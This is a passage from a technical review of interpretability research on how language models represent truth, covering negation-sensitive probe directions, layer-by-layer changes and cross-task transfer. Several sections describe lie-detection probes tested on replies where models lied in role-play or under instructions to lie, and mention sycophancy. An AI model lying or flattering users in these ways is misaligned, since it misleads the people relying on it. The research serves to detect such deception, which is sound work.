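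Only the first coordinate records truth, but the two coordinates are always equal in affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those statements cannot learn which one to use. A difference-of-means probe uses both and points along the diagonal (1, 1). If the axes are equally long, it scores true affirmative statements 2 and false ones −2, but it scores all negated statements 0, whether they are true or false.

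Bürger and colleagues checked that the axes were not specific to the training topics by fitting them on all topics but one and testing them on the one left out. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected from the two-dimensional model. They found a similar plane in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and in four other models from the LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma families, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

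The same plane can be described with t_A and t_N as its axes, and a statement could then be classified by first deciding whether it is negated and then using the matching direction. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along t_G but not along t_P, so the model apparently represents them as neither affirmative nor negated. This also suggests that t_P relates specifically to negation. If it were a general axis for opposites, the two kinds of number comparison should have separated along it too, since they had separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B, though that is a different model.

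### The angle between the affirmative and negated directions

Write g for the length of t_G and h for the length of t_P. The dot product of the affirmative and negated directions is

t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = g² − h²

If the axes are perpendicular, t_A and t_N both have length √(g² + h²), so their cosine similarity is

(g² − h²) / (g² + h²)

This is the same formula as for Marks and Tegmark's features f⁺ and f⁻. The ratio h/g also determines how an affirmative probe treats negated statements:

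| h/g | Cosine of t_A and t_N | Affirmative scores (true, false) | Negated scores (true, false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | 5, −5 | −3, 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.25, −1.25 | 0.75, −0.75 |

The scores are dot products with t_A when g is 1.

Part of this result holds even if the axes are not perpendicular. The cross terms in the dot product cancel, so the angle between t_A and t_N is obtuse when h is greater than g and acute when h is smaller. The axes are exactly perpendicular when t_A and t_N have the same length, that is, when true and false statements are equally far apart in affirmative and negated form.

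*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* gives an example in which h is clearly larger. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each fact written in all four forms, the cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If the axes are perpendicular, t_P must be about 1.6 times as long as t_G. On held-out facts, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative statements but only 0.079 for negated ones, so it ranked nearly all the negated statements in reverse. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

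This gives another explanation for the failure on negation, which Bao and colleagues attributed to less capable models rather than to the probes. An affirmative probe fails on negation whenever h is greater than g, even if the model has a usable t_G. Failure on all six topics in Llama-2-7B therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general truth direction, since t_P may just have been longer than t_G at the layer they examined. The ratio of h to g also changes within a single model. According to Poulis and colleagues, t_P dominates in early layers and t_G in middle ones.

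The model can also explain why adding negated statements helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. If a fraction q of the training statements are negated, the single direction that fits them best is

(1 − q) t_A + q t_N = t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P

The unwanted part disappears only when q is one half. Bürger and colleagues avoided this unwanted part by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. In the test on negated facts, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so q was about 0.03 and, by the formula, 93% of t_P would have remained. Their classifier was a neural network, so the formula can only approximate what it learned.

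### Why a general truth direction requires extra computation

The second coordinate, b = τp, is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed. It equals τ for an affirmative statement and −τ for a negated one. For "The city of Paris is not in France", p is −1 and b is 1, because Paris is in France. The statement's own truth value is the product τ = bp, which is −1 here.

A model might obtain b from the association between Paris and France, and p from the word "not". But if the activations encoded only these two features, each along its own direction, no linear probe could separate true statements from false ones. The probe would need a score w₁b + w₂p + c that is positive for every true statement and negative for every false one. True statements have (b, p) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the scores for these two cases add up to 2c. False statements have (b, p) equal to (1, −1)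 or (−1, 1), and those scores also add up to 2c. So 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

The least-squares fit would also give a t_G of zero, because the average activations for true and false statements would be the same. Instead, Bürger and colleagues found that t_G separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements together. By layer 12, then, LLaMA3-8B has combined the proposition and its polarity nonlinearly and represents the result along a separate direction.

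It is less clear that the model does this to represent truth. Computer scientists call a product of this kind an exclusive or (XOR), and language models seem to represent many XORs that have no obvious use. The discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions one that combines whether a statement is true with whether a text contains the word "banana". One commenter suggests that such XORs are side effects. If a model represents one feature slightly differently when another is present, a probe may pick up the small difference. Another commenter points out that a model could need to combine a feature with the presence of "not" to capture the word's effect.

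An accidental XOR should produce only a weak separation, whereas t_G closely matches the largest component of the truth-related variance in LLaMA3-8B. There is also some causal evidence that t_G affects a model's answers, at least when the prompt asks whether a statement is true. Bürger and colleagues did not alter any activations, but Marks and Tegmark changed LLaMA-2-13B's answers using the difference of means over cities and negated cities, which is essentially t_G for a single topic.

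### How many dimensions the evidence supports

A two-term model always produces two directions, so Bürger and colleagues needed another way to check for a third. They centred each dataset and averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. They then ran a principal component analysis on the averages.

With only affirmative statements, the first principal component accounts for about 60% of the variance. With both affirmative and negated statements, the first two components together account for more than 60%. Of these two, the first has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and the second has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with t_P. Principal components are always perpendicular, so the angle between t_G and t_P must be within about 26 degrees of a right angle.

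These percentages depend on the number of averages. After centring, the true and false averages of a balanced dataset are opposites, so each dataset contributes one direction, and the six affirmative and six negated datasets contribute twelve. If these directions were perpendicular and equally long, any two components would account for 2/12 of the variance, or 17%. The observed figure is far higher, which is good evidence that the topics share most of their truth-related structure. But up to 40% of the variance in the averages lies outside the plane. Some of that may be sampling noise, because the smallest dataset has only 164 statements.

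The plane contains most of what distinguishes true statements from false ones in these datasets, but the same two components account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

Bürger and colleagues then added conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations of the statements, and no third large component appeared. A direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also separated true from false conjunctions and disjunctions well, and adding these to the training data helped only slightly.

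After Bürger and colleagues removed the plane from the activations, true and false city statements remained linearly separable. Removing the difference between their means would have prevented this, so that direction must point partly out of the plane. Bürger and colleagues attribute this to features that correlate with truth only within one topic. A direction trained on the remaining activations for affirmative and negated city statements did not separate true from false statements on other topics, which supports their explanation. But when they added conjunctions about cities to the training data, the direction separated true from false conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics. Compound statements therefore seem to share some structure beyond t_G and t_P, though too little to show up as a third component.

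For these reasons, Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional. They note that other kinds of statement might reveal further directions or nonlinear structure, and that these could differ between models.

### A third direction for polarity

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found three directions in Llama-2-7B using a method that needs no truth labels. For each city, they wrote an affirmative and a negated statement with the correct country, and the same pair with an incorrect country, then added the four activations together. What the statements have in common, such as the city, builds up in the sum. Truth, the truth of the un-negated proposition, and polarity cancel out, because each is positive in two of the statements and negative in the other two.

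The task is then to find directions along which the sums vary much less than the separate activations do. If each row of C is the sum for one city and X contains all the separate activations, these directions are the solutions of

(CᵀC − XᵀX) n = λn

with the most negative values of λ. The solutions n are called eigenvectors, and the method needs to know only which four statements belong together. On cities held out for evaluation, the first eigenvector separated statements by truth, the second by the truth of the un-negated proposition, and the third by polarity.

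The first two correspond to t_G and t_P. The third is absent from the model of Bürger and colleagues because they centre the affirmative and negated datasets separately, which removes any constant difference between them. The two results therefore agree. The averages of four kinds of statement span at most three dimensions around their centre, so no more than three could have been found.

This method always returns perpendicular eigenvectors, so the orthogonality of the three directions, which Schouten and Bloem emphasise, is less informative than the fact that each eigenvector matches a single feature. If the model's own directions had been far from perpendicular, the eigenvectors would probably have been mixtures of them.

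Schouten and Bloem found a direction in Llama-2-7B that separates true city statements from false ones in both polarities, although Bao and colleagues' affirmative probes failed in the same model. Bao and colleagues read layer 12 and Schouten and Bloem read layer 16, which may explain part of the difference.

### Finding the polarity-sensitive direction without polarity labels

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also recovers t_P without using labels for which statements are negated. The dataset mixes affirmative and negated pairs, each containing a true and a false statement with the same polarity. The method subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, then uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which is closely related to PCA, to find the direction along which the differences are largest. At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the t_P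 computed from labels, but only 0.157 with t_G.

The two-axis model predicts this result. The difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) in an affirmative pair and 2(t_G − t_P) in a negated one. For any direction u of length one, the squared projections of the two differences add up to

8[(u · t_G)² + (u · t_P)²]

If the axes are perpendicular, this is largest when u points along the longer one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, so the method finds t_P. But in LLaMA3-8B the first principal component matched t_G, so the Qwen result doesn't support the preprint's general conclusion that polarity is the dominant axis of the differences whenever both kinds of statement are present.

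The method also requires whoever writes the pairs to know that one statement is true and the other false, although the SVD gives the same direction whichever comes first. The preprint tested the recovery of t_P on only one small model.

### Using the axes to detect lies

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on these findings, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). They train it in four steps:

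1. Fit t_G by least squares on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Use logistic regression to find a polarity direction, which points from negated statements to affirmative ones.
3. Project each activation onto these two directions, which reduces it to two numbers.
4. Fit a second logistic regression to the two numbers, to predict whether the statement is true.

The polarity direction in the second step is the third direction of Schouten and Bloem, not t_P. TTPD needs it because a new statement has no dataset average to subtract. Without centring, affirmative and negated statements have slightly different positions along t_G, so the classifier uses the polarity score to adjust its threshold.

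Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with three other methods, giving the difference-of-means probe a fitted threshold to make the comparison fair. They tested the methods on statements about a topic left out of training, and on replies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct had written in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent answering a question about termites. Each of the 26 scenarios had one version with an incentive to lie and one without.

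| Accuracy | TTPD | Logistic regression | Difference of means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 84.8% |
| Role-play replies | 93.8% | 79% | 90.5% | 73% |

TTPD is no better than logistic regression on unseen topics. It does better on the role-play replies, where logistic regression also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

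Much of this advantage comes from the difference of means. If every dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, the difference of means over all of them is exactly 2t_G, so the two methods use the same direction. The remaining gap, 3.3 points on the role-play replies, must come from the adjustment for polarity. Logistic regression had a worse direction, and its scores separated lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with about 1.00 for t_G.

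Most of TTPD's errors in the role-play scenarios came from where it placed the threshold. It misclassified about 8 replies, nearly all of them lies, even though another threshold along t_G would have separated lies from truthful replies almost perfectly. Threshold placement also caused the errors on cities, where TTPD classified about 200 false statements as true despite an AUROC of 1.0. On statements about inventors, such as "Ernesto Blanco did not live in the U.S.", the direction itself failed to separate true from false.

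TTPD also makes no use of t_P. The average true and false statements are 2g apart along t_G, but 2√(g² + h²) apart along t_A or t_N, which is 41% farther if g = h. A linear classifier can't exploit this, because a higher value along t_P indicates truth in affirmative statements but falsehood in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear classifier could do better, and expect a large improvement for Gemma-7B in particular.

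Bürger and colleagues computed the role-play accuracies on only 104 of the 208 replies, those that one of them had judged to be unambiguous lies or unambiguously truthful. On 18 more ambiguous lies, TTPD was right 59% of the time. The model also lied mostly in the scenarios that gave it an incentive to lie, so a classifier could do well by detecting the incentive instead of the lie. To check for this, Bürger and colleagues looked at honest replies given despite an incentive. TTPD classified 82% of them correctly on average over repeated training runs, but there were only six such replies.

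*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) later tested lie detectors on a harder kind of role-play. It collected 8,916 responses from three models that had adopted personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes it evaluated from earlier work failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting a difference between prompts.

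## How the arrangement changes with layer, task, instructions and wording

Bürger and colleagues fitted their two axes at one layer of each model, using prompts that contained only the statement. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of a similar model, and argue that the plane these axes span is a temporary stage in how the model computes truth. They and other researchers have also varied the statements' difficulty and wording, and the instructions around them.

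### The two axes from layer to layer

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along the general direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 0.38 of this variance and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used, each accounts for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounts for more than t_P, and t_P's share is shrinking.

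These shares give a rough idea of the angle between the affirmative and negated truth directions. If the axes are perpendicular, the variance along them is proportional to g² and h², the squares of their lengths, so the cosine (g² − h²)/(g² + h²) becomes

(share of t_G − share of t_P) / (share of t_G + share of t_P)

This is about −0.6 at layer 7, zero at layer 12 and positive from layer 16. These figures are only illustrative, because the two axes together leave about half of the variance unexplained at layer 7 and a third at layer 12.

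Still, the probes performed as expected from the angles. From layer 8 onward, probes trained on affirmative city statements separate true ones from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they rank false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, they start to work on both affirmative and negated statements. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions that separate true from false statements in the cities and negated cities datasets are opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same.

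As with Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers, the reversed ranking suggests that the early probes respond to whether a statement would be true without the "not". The later growth of t_G suggests that the model then combines this with the negation. Poulis and colleagues' claim that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity is therefore not quite right.

Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were farthest apart relative to their spread. A long t_P increases this distance as much as a long t_G does, so this criterion can select a layer where t_P is still prominent even if a later layer has a cleaner general direction.

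### Retrieval, counting and arithmetic

To vary the difficulty, Poulis and colleagues used six factual tasks and three arithmetic ones:

| Task | What it requires | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States | 1,594 |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Boston is not in Australia | 1,594 |
| F2 | Two facts | It is the case both that [city statement] and [city statement] | 1,594 |
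| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille | 2,000 |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 2,000 |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: [six cities] | 2,000 |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 |
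| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 1,000 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 1,000 |

False equations are off by between 1 and 10, so the error is not obvious. The factual tasks all draw on knowledge of where cities are. Besides Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it. All four models are instruction-tuned, which may itself affect truth directions.

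In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for F0 to F3 become almost perfect in the early to middle layers. F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks become separable much later. At layer 12, a probe for single arithmetic operations still has an AUROC of about 0.65.

F3 behaves like a retrieval task probably because it doesn't require counting. With two cities, "exactly 2 are in France" means that both are, so the model can treat the statement as a conjunction. The AUROC falls from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with five, and most of the drop occurs when the third city is added.

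Probes trained on one level of difficulty often fail on the next. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4. A probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

It is unclear why truth is so hard to detect in the difficult tasks. At layer 25, the probe's direction carries 17% of the total variance for F0 and 29% for F2, but only about 1% for F4, F5 and single operations. A direction with so little variance is hard to learn from 700 to 1,400 training statements in 4,096 dimensions, so more data might improve the probes. The model may also be unable to check a long equation without writing out the steps, in which case its activations would not represent whether the equation is true. Analysing the models' own answers would help to distinguish these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues did not do this.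 They note that the harder statements are also longer.

### Asking the model to judge a statement

Poulis and colleagues next put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the activation at the final colon. For F0, F1 and F2, the truth directions from these prompts were almost perpendicular to those from statements alone. Three other instructions, such as one asking whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE", gave directions closely aligned with those from the first instruction. Truth also became separable at later layers in some tasks, especially F3.

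Probes trained on statements alone did not transfer reliably to the new prompt. Their performance dropped sharply at particular layers for F0 and F1, and was much worse throughout for F3 to F5. The arithmetic probes' performance dropped less.

The control experiments suggest that much of the change in direction comes from where the activation is read. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. But removing "Answer:" while keeping the question brought the directions back into close alignment with those from statements alone, so the question by itself barely changes the truth direction at the end of the statement. Even a meaningless opening, "Green table running bright.", changed the direction considerably when "Answer:" followed the statement, although less than the questions did. After "Answer:", the model is about to reply, and Marks and Tegmark had found that activations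 at such a position encode the reply.

The question does seem to affect transfer between tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on single operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2 without instructions and 1.0 with them. Probes trained on two operations transferred weakly without instructions but reached 0.96 with them. Neither the meaningless opening nor "Read the following sentence." had this effect. A model asked to judge a statement may prepare the same kind of reply for equations as for statements about cities, and the probe may detect that reply. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearest for probes trained on the counting tasks.

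### Instructions to lie

When a model replies honestly, its reply agrees with the truth, so these experiments cannot distinguish a representation of the truth from one of the reply. Instructing the model to lie makes the reply and the truth differ. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements were true, using either an honest instruction or one of 156 instructions to lie, such as "Give answers that oppose what is true." At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements under both instructions, then the cosine between the two differences.

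In the early layers, the directions are nearly parallel. The cosine starts to fall at around layer 9, passes through zero and approaches −1 in later layers. Yang and colleagues measured this change as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. A drop of 2 would be a complete reversal. The average over 148 lying prompts was 1.45, and random relabelling of the statements produced drops this large less than once in 10,000 attempts. When the model failed to lie, the average was 1.03, though this comes from only six prompts.

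Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation of the truth direction, but the same cosines could arise without any axis turning. Suppose the activations contain a truth component of length t and, perpendicular to it, a component of length r for the planned reply. Under the honest instruction, true and false statements differ by the sum of the two. Under the lying instruction, the reply component changes sign. The cosine between the differences is then

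(t² − r²) / (t² + r²)

The formula is the same as for affirmative and negated statements, with the reply component replacing t_P. A reply component that grows from layer to layer would therefore look like a rotation even if the truth component did not move.

An intervention by Yang and colleagues fits this account. During honest runs, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer, with average outputs from lying runs. Replacing a few heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, produced most of the change in the answers, and the rotation grew as the answers changed. Replacing the same number of random heads did almost nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, not that one produces the other.

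They also found a drop of 1.40 in a task that involved no lying, where the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. The evidence for sycophancy, where the user states a wrong opinion and the model must agree, is much weaker. The drop was 1.16, but random labels gave a drop at least as large 63% of the time. For a 32-layer model, the measure is the largest of 256 differences, so noise alone can produce a high value. Yang and colleagues still count sycophancy as a case of rotation.

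Other evidence points to similar depths. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under all three types of instruction. They also used sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation using a few features out of many thousands. For statements about cities, Llama's features differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions at around layers 10 to 15.

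Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and changes only which answer it selects. Their probes are weak evidence for this. If a model lies consistently, its reply is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that can predict the reply can also recover the truth. Some models also fail to lie when instructed to. The deceptive instruction reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on affirmative statements from 97% to 10%, but Mistral-7B's fell only from 96% to 92%.

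### Adding context

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied how truth vectors change when a model receives a passage of evidence along with a claim. Their material included fact-checks, film synopses and legal bills. They told the model to write a completion supporting each claim or one refuting it, with and without the passage. One of the two completions is true and the other false, and the truth vector is the activation just before the true one minus the activation just before the false one.

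The study measured the angle between the vectors with and without context, and the ratio of the size with context to the size without it. A ratio above 1 means context moves the two activations farther apart.

| Model | Angle starts to fall | Smallest angle | Size ratio, final layer | Datasets with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Around layer 9 | Near layer 15 | 1.01 to 1.34 | 7 of 8 |
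| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Around layer 9 | Near layer 15 | 0.85 to 1.18 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layers 14–16 | Layers 20–25 | 0.98 to 1.13 | 5 of 8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Layers 14–16 | Layers 20–25 | 0.95 to 1.26 | 5 of 8 |

In early layers, the vectors with and without context are nearly perpendicular. The angle between them shrinks considerably in the middle layers but never reaches zero. After that, it usually stays about the same, but in three of the models it grows again when the context contradicts what the model has learned.

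Contradictory passages also had a larger effect than irrelevant text. In the final layer of Llama, they changed the angle by 13 to 22 degrees more than passages of random characters, random words or unrelated prose did. In SmolLM, the difference was only 2 to 5 degrees. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that relevant context mainly affects direction in larger models and size in smaller ones, but they tested only two of each. For legal texts, relevant and random passages often had similar effects.

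The angle between these vectors and the ratio of their sizes show how context affects the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it. The vectors have less to do with truth than their name suggests. Relabelling a true claim as false would reverse its vector both with and without context, so the angle and ratio would be the same even if every truth label were wrong. This difference between supporting and refuting may be related to truth, particularly when the context conflicts with the model's knowledge, but it is a different quantity from the truth direction in a statement that the model only reads.

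### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the statements themselves by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating the statements into French and Spanish, and negating them. They tested ten models on Azaria and Mitchell's statements and on three question-and-answer datasets.

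They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, text with high perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rare in those data.

On the original true–false statements, linear and nonlinear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Performance fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the nonlinear probe. Asking the model whether the statements were true gave a steeper slope, −0.64. The nonlinear probe deteriorated most in Llama-3.1-70B and hardly at all in Gemma-3-4B. On exam questions, the decline was about as steep for those Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered correctly as for the full set.

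Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered dataset, so the decline means that true and false statements became harder to separate, not that an old probe pointed in the wrong direction. The retraining also explains why negation had almost no effect in their tests, although Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers, which were trained mostly on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones.

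Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all the results. Translation reduced the AUROC considerably without measurably increasing perplexity. Bürger and colleagues had found that German translations fitted their two-dimensional plane without adding a third large component, so the effect may depend on the languages, the statements or the quality of the machine translation. Typos are also ambiguous evidence, because if a typo makes a city's name unrecognisable, the model may be unable to recover the statement's meaning. Poor separation would then be weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

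### What holds across layers and prompts

When Poulis and colleagues applied a criterion like that of Bürger and colleagues to all nine tasks, it selected different layers for different tasks, so any single layer will favour some tasks over others. At layer 12, poor transfer between cities and equations would be weak evidence that the model represents their truth differently, because truth is still barely readable in the equations. Success at one layer can also be misleading, since the probe for cities is almost perfect at layer 8 but gets the negated statements backwards there.

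A claim about the direction or dimension of truth therefore needs to specify the layer, the token position and the prompt. If the activation comes from just before an answer, the claim also needs a test in which the answer differs from the truth.

Results are most stable for simple factual statements. For F0 to F3, the probe directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct change abruptly in the middle layers, and those from later layers resemble one another. Neighbouring layers would resemble each other somewhat anyway, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but the later directions also work better. Later-layer probes trained on affirmative city statements classify negations and conjunctions well, and Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer among these three tasks in all four models, with and without instructions. The three tasks share the same cities and countries,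 so the strongest sign that the late direction is more general is that probes trained on single-operation arithmetic also transfer to them.

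## Grouping by topic and task, and truth directions that do not align

Marks and Tegmark could see true and false statements separate in the top principal components because little else varied in their datasets. In a mixture of geography, biology and arithmetic, activations group by subject first, and true and false statements separate only within each group. Researchers disagree about whether these groups share a truth direction. Some report a single boundary that works across many tasks, while others report a separate boundary for each task.

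### Why subject matter dominates

Suppose a model with d = 2 represents topic along the first coordinate and truth along the second, and a dataset contains equal numbers of four kinds of statement:

| Statement | Activation | After subtracting the topic's average |
|---|---|---|
| City, true | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| City, false | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Arithmetic, true | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Arithmetic, false | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |

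The variance is 25 along the topic axis and 1 along the truth axis, so truth accounts for 1/26 of the total, or about 4%. A principal component analysis would find the topic axis first. Subtracting each topic's average removes the topic coordinate, and truth then accounts for all the remaining variance. Real activations behave similarly. Before centring, the plane that Bürger and colleagues found accounted for only about 10% of the variance.

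Topics differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and the words likely to come next, all of which affect the activations. Such clusters can form even within a topic, as they did for number comparisons in LLaMA-2-7B.

Separate clusters don't imply separate truth directions. In the example, the step from false to true is (0, 2) for both topics, so a probe trained on cities classifies arithmetic perfectly, although the clusters are five times as far apart as the true and false statements within them. If arithmetic had a truth axis of its own, at right angles to the one for cities, the clusters would be just as distinct. (Bürger and colleagues did find some topic-specific separation outside their plane.)

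Topics can also differ in their average position along the truth axis. If true arithmetic statements had a truth coordinate of 4 and false ones had 2, the probe for cities would still rank them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But its threshold of 0 would label all of them true, so its accuracy would be 50%.

Another problem arises when topics contain different proportions of true statements. If 80% of the city statements are true but only 20% of the arithmetic ones, the difference of means over the mixture is (−6, 2), which points mostly along the topic axis. Labels that record whether a model answered correctly are prone to this, because models do better on some datasets than on others.

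### One boundary for many tasks

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a single flat boundary between correct and incorrect text. They collected 49 datasets and grouped them into 17 tasks, such as fact checking, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the eight datasets from the other three tasks, which were short factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion.

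Liu and colleagues placed an answer after each question and recorded the models' activations at the last token, rather than having the models generate answers. Some wrong answers came from the other options in multiple-choice questions. For open questions and summaries, GPT-4 usually wrote a plausible but false answer.

The first experiments used probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a common choice in earlier work. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, logistic regression was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA data but only 54.4% accurate on the eight test datasets. For the difference of means, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3%. The probes labelled a text correct whenever its score was at least zero, so a badly placed threshold may explain some of the drop.

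For the main experiment, they used the outputs of attention heads, which gave accuracies at least three points higher than the residual stream. LLaMA2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each one, picked the heads that worked best for each training dataset, and joined the outputs of all these heads into one long vector. They then trained a single linear probe on the joined vectors. The table gives average accuracy on the three unseen tasks, in per cent:

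| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Asking the model | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 70.47 | 69.24 | 64.76 | 60.92 |
| Mistral-7b | 77.11 | 72.15 | 59.10 | 64.30 |
| LLaMA2-13b-chat | 73.88 | 72.57 | 72.65 | 66.11 |

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as they added training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The variety of the training data evidently matters more than the amount. They take this as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, though they say only that one may exist.

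The probe's training tasks include versions of two test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, in which GPT-4 had expanded the short answers into full sentences, so some of the test data were not entirely new to the probe.

The probe may also have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. In the summary datasets, the correct summaries came with the original data, and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. Adding training data from the test datasets raised logistic regression's accuracy from 64% to 90% on XSum, a summary dataset, but only from 64% to 67% on Natural Questions, which has short answers. Short answers leave little room for style, so the difference suggests that the summaries contain a cue unrelated to truth. GPT-4 also wrote wrong answers for some training datasets, so this cue could have helped the probe transfer between tasks.

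### Seven tasks with different directions

Results have been less encouraging for answers that models generate themselves. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained linear probes to detect a model's errors on ten datasets and tested each probe on the other nine. It scored transfer as the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so that a reversed signal would also count. Scores therefore cannot fall below 0.5, and values slightly above that are weak evidence of transfer.

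In Mistral-7b-instruct, the transferred probes rarely did better than a baseline that used only the model's output scores for the tokens of its answer. Most exceptions were transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or applying common sense. The researchers conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, examined the directions themselves. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and seven datasets:

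| Type of question | Datasets |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Natural Questions, SimpleQA |
| Questions with a passage to read | TriviaQA, SQuAD |
| Biology | BioASQ |
| Mathematics | SVAMP (simple arithmetic), GSM8K (word problems) |

Each model answered the questions, and another language model judged the answers against the correct ones. For the main results, Azizian and colleagues took Qwen's final-layer activation, a vector of 3,584 numbers, at the token that ends the answer. They trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset.

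In a t-SNE plot, which draws points close together if they are neighbours in the original space, the activations for most tasks formed separate clusters. Biology and mathematics were clearly apart, and the general-knowledge sets were slightly mixed. Correct and incorrect answers differed much less than the tasks did.

Probes transferred among Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, but most other combinations lost a lot of performance. The cosine between the probes for Natural Questions and TriviaQA was above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of those coordinates, while the Natural Questions and TriviaQA probes shared more than 30%.

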